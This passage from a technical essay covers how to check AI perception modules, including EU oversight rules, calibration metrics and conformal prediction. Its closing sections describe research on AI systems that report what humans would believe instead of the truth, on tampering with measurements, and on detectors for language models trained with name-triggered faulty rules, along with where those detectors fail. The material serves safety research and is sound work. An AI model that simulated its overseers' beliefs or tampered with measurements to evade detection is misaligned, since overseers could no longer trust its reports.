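The earlier experiments with ResNet18 and CLIP give a rough example. CLIP misclassified 1.2 percent of all the test photographs, but 11 percent (18) of the 163 that ResNet18 got wrong, about nine times its overall rate. The models tend to fail on the same photographs, presumably because some are hard for both. A checker that flagged every disagreement between the two would still have caught at least 145 of ResNet18's 163 errors, or 89 percent.

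The photographs were clear and showed ten familiar classes. CLIP's accuracy collapsed when the brightness changed, so on those images most of the errors the same checker flagged would have been its own.

Newer models are more capable, but they may still make the same errors as people. Xu and colleagues found human-like errors in vision-language models. Such errors are useful in a model meant to predict what a person would say, but they are a drawback in one meant to find what people overlook.

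Before relying on such a checker, a tester should compare it with carefully reviewed labels, both on frames the module got right and on frames it got wrong. The correct frames show how many false alarms to expect, and the incorrect ones show how many errors the checker would miss. As with human labels, people also need to review a random sample of the frames where the checker and the module agree.

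### The human oversight duty in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

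The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by section A of the Act's first annex.

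In the Act as adopted in 2024, section A includes medical devices. Cars and civil aircraft are in section B, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for them.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. According to RSNA, the radiological society that published the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, Dratsch suggests reducing the bias by showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The study tested none of these measures. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider could measure the share its overseers catch by planting errors of the kinds its system makes, including objects that the system fails to mark.

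## Inputs from which a person cannot tell what is correct

Planting an error requires knowing the right output. For some inputs, nobody can work out the right output from the sensor data. The object may be hidden or far away, or the data may be radar returns that people can't read. A network may find a pattern in a scan that specialists don't see, or the camera may show something false.

When an object is hidden, the input often contains too little information for a definite answer, so the specification has to accept an uncertain one. In the other cases, a definite answer usually exists, but the checker has to find it by some means other than looking at the input.

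### Probabilities for hidden objects

The hidden car in the nuScenes recording may have braked or kept its speed while no laser pulse reached it. Suppose the data fit a car 10 metres away and a car 15 metres away equally well. A network trained to minimise squared error would report 12.5 metres, where there is no car. Reporting a probability for each position, or just the set "10 or 15 metres", would be more useful because the planner could then prepare for the nearer position.

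A specification for such outputs has to say how good the probabilities should be. The usual requirement is calibration, which means that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.3, about 30 should be correct, as *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) puts it. Testers often measure it with the expected calibration error (ECE). According to *Cal-DETR* (2023), they sort the predictions into B bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weight the gaps by the number of predictions:

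ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. For 1,000 detections, the result might be:

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05. The detector is overconfident at 0.60 and underconfident at 0.30.

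The calibration measure for object detectors uses precision in place of accuracy, so it covers only the boxes the detector drew. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) points out that missed objects don't affect it. A hidden pedestrian without a box, for example, has no confidence score to check. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists one measure that does count missed objects, though it has several adjustable parameters. A designer could also have the module output the probability that somebody is standing behind each parked van. The tester would then have a number to check for every van, even if the detector drew no box for a person there.

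### Why calibration does not certify a single answer

Suppose 400 of the 500 detections in the top row come from daytime frames and are all correct, while the other 100 come from night-time frames and 50 of them are correct. The row is perfectly calibrated, but a night-time detection with a confidence of 0.90 is right only half the time.

A tester can find this problem by separating day from night, but each group may still hide differences, such as between dry and wet roads. Dividing the data further eventually leaves one detection per group, which is either right or wrong. Calibration describes a group of predictions, so a single frame cannot show whether a confidence of 0.90 is correct.

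Position in the image can have the same effect as darkness. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) compared two ways of correcting a detector's confidence scores. The method that also used the position and size of each bounding box gave better calibration across the image, but it had a higher expected calibration error, 2.2 percent compared with 1.1 percent for the method that ignored them.

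Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful either. If the detector in the table gave all 1,000 detections a confidence of 0.68, which is their overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but the planner could no longer use the scores to separate reliable detections from doubtful ones.

Sets of possible answers have similar limits. Conformal prediction is a common way to build such sets. Suppose a tester measures the size of a module's distance errors on 99 labelled objects and finds that the 95th smallest is 1.8 metres. The module then reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 1.8 metres. If new objects come from the same mix as the labelled ones, this range has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true distance.

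That probability is an average over all objects. If 90 percent of objects are clearly visible and their ranges are always right, the ranges for the hidden 10 percent need to be right only half the time to reach 95 percent overall (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95). The tester can set a separate range for hidden objects, but this requires knowing the true distances of enough of them. The specification also has to limit the width of the ranges, because a module could otherwise always be right by reporting "between 0 and 200 metres", which is too wide to be useful.

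### Sensors that people cannot read

A person checking the radar returns from the Tempe crash could not have told whether the software's first classification of the woman, as a vehicle, was correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a drone streams its lidar points to a person who can't interpret them. The drone's software may estimate an object's shape and distance much better than the person can, although both have the same data.

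Later frames are the easiest independent evidence to obtain, because the recording already contains them. A handful of lidar points 80 metres away may turn out to be a cyclist when the car is 20 metres from them, and the checker can then apply that class to the earlier frames. Somebody has to confirm that the track follows the same object throughout, because tracks in the KITTI excerpt did not always do so. Objects that turn off before the car gets close often cannot be identified this way, so the checked sample will contain too few of them. This method also cannot help a moving car decide whether to brake, because the later frames do not exist yet.

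A camera mounted beside the radar can show what was in the scene at the same moment. However, engineers have to buy the camera and align it with the radar in space and time, and it helps least in darkness and fog, where the radar is most needed. On a test track, engineers can place a known object at a measured position, so nobody has to recognise it in the radar data. But each combination of object, distance and weather needs its own test, and engineers test only the combinations they thought of.

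### Findings that experts do not see

Eye doctors don't normally try to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but neural networks can do it fairly well. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a network gives a random woman's photograph a higher "female" score than a random man's. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network from 2018 reached 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated that result.

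Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, also trained a network to predict sex, using photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network had an AUROC of 0.93, and its accuracy fell from 86.5 percent to 78.6 percent on photographs from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, predicted sex in a more varied group of patients, with an AUROC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional OCT scans.

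Researchers have since measured some differences that could explain these results. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinal photographs had more green and blue than men's, a more oval optic disc, and one artery that ran closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical model using such measurements reached an AUROC of about 0.78 in young adults. The networks may not use these same differences.

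In this case, a checker who rejected every finding that experts can't see would have rejected a real one. Requirements based on which image changes people tolerate don't help, because people couldn't reliably judge the original image. The network still needs checking, since its error rate rose from 13.5 to 21.4 percent on photographs from outside sources. Patient records provide the correct answer for every photograph with very little effort.

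Checking a prediction of future disease is harder. Follow-up of the kind De Fauw and colleagues relied on can take months or years, and some patients stop attending. Treatment may also prevent the predicted disease, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

A biopsy gives an answer sooner, but it can cause complications, so doctors normally perform one only when they suspect disease. Suppose a module flags 100 of 1,000 patients, biopsies confirm disease in 60 of them, and nobody biopsies the other 900. These results can be used to estimate the module's precision but not its recall, because nobody knows how many of the 900 have the disease. If 1 percent do, the module found 60 of 69 cases, or 87 percent. If 5 percent do, it found 60 of 105, or 57 percent.

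### When the camera shows something false

A faulty or manipulated camera can produce a clear image of something that isn't there. Checks on consecutive frames may not help if the false images are consistent with each other. In *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), a check based on a model's own predictions flagged every clip with one isolated false frame, but only 42 to 59 percent of clips with a consistent false sequence.

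The system may still have information that would expose the deception. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to reveal such information. Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor receives video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Other software searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

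Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal features to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the same features to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

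People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in all of these:

- A direct translator looks up where the predictor places the diamond and puts the answer into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video.

If the diamond is gone but the video shows it in place, and both models are asked whether it is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Their training scores are identical, so the scores are no reason to prefer the translator. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. Any perception module trained on labelled images has the same ambiguity, because an annotator who sees only the image can reward the module only for what the image appears to show.

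Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and looked for a case in which each would fail:

| Proposed remedy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A person secretly plans the tampering and labels the result | The reporter simulates the most thorough person possible, who still misses tampering beyond human understanding |
| AI assistants help people understand more | The predictor may acquire knowledge that people could gain only at far greater cost |
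| People adopt whatever model of the world predicts best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translation gets harder as the predictor grows, but simulating a person doesn't |
| Penalise slow reporters | The training cases may be easy enough to simulate a person quickly |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A reporter can simulate a person for one predictor and give nonsense for the rest |
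| Penalise inconsistent answers to different inputs | A reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks that people are able to apply |

Another remedy is to penalise reporters that depend on the predicted video, since a translator should need only the earlier steps of the computation. But a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond permanently, and decide later whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict what a person will believe without using the video. If it reports that belief, it avoids the penalty but gives a wrong answer if the diamond is later stolen.

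These counterexamples show only that a remedy can fail, so training might still produce a translator. Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training would produce a dishonest system, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine internal features. But a probe trained on human judgements could still have this problem, because it may find the features for "a person would see a diamond" rather than "there is a diamond".

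Other work tries to change what the system learns. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a language model during training how good its evaluator is, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal one. This depends on the model generalising correctly to an evaluator it never had. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that must state the hidden causes behind its predictions in ordinary language, but concedes that beliefs the system can't put into words may stay hidden.

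### Experiments on detecting tampering

A failed attempt at tampering can leave evidence. If somebody fakes the feed from only one of two cameras in the vault, the two feeds don't match. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether a detector could learn from such mismatches to recognise cases where every measurement had been faked.

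Their version of the vault is a short computer program with a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" change the list, and three measurements then check it for hardness, shine and the word "Diamond". In a real positive, the diamond is there and all three measurements indicate a diamond. In a fake positive, all three indicate a diamond but it is gone, for example because the robber left an equally hard rock and the protector had altered the other two measurements.

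Roger and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then trained probes on its internal features. The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 others with no record of the truth. The best probe, trained to distinguish programs with conflicting measurements from trusted ones, told real positives from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, trained to distinguish trusted positives from all other positives, reached 0.91.

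With a threshold chosen without true labels, the best probe let through only 3.8 percent of the fakes. But if the scores of fake and real diamonds followed bell curves of equal width, the same threshold would reject more than a third of the real ones.

The method did less well on other tasks. For stories about an AI system that may deceive an auditor, the same kind of probe was the best method but far from perfect, and some simpler methods did worse than guessing. For computer programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers. An incorrect program can fail some tests without any tampering, so conflicting test results are weak evidence of tampering. The researchers also created all the fake positives, and no AI system was trying to avoid detection.

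Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual internal features instead of conflicting measurements. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. A simple detector, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) had used earlier, measures how far a feature vector h lies from those of easy, trusted examples:

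distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the trusted vectors, and Σ describes how they vary. With only one feature, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average.

The best detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test examples averaged an AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral 7B but only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked for every model and task. Using many names instead of only "Alice" and "Bob" made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly learned to recognise the name.

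The best Llama detector did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.81) than on those where it gave a wrong one (0.77). It therefore detected that the model was working differently, whether or not the answer was wrong. A similar detector on a perception module could raise an alarm for any unfamiliar input, such as genuine scans from a new manufacturer's retinal scanner.
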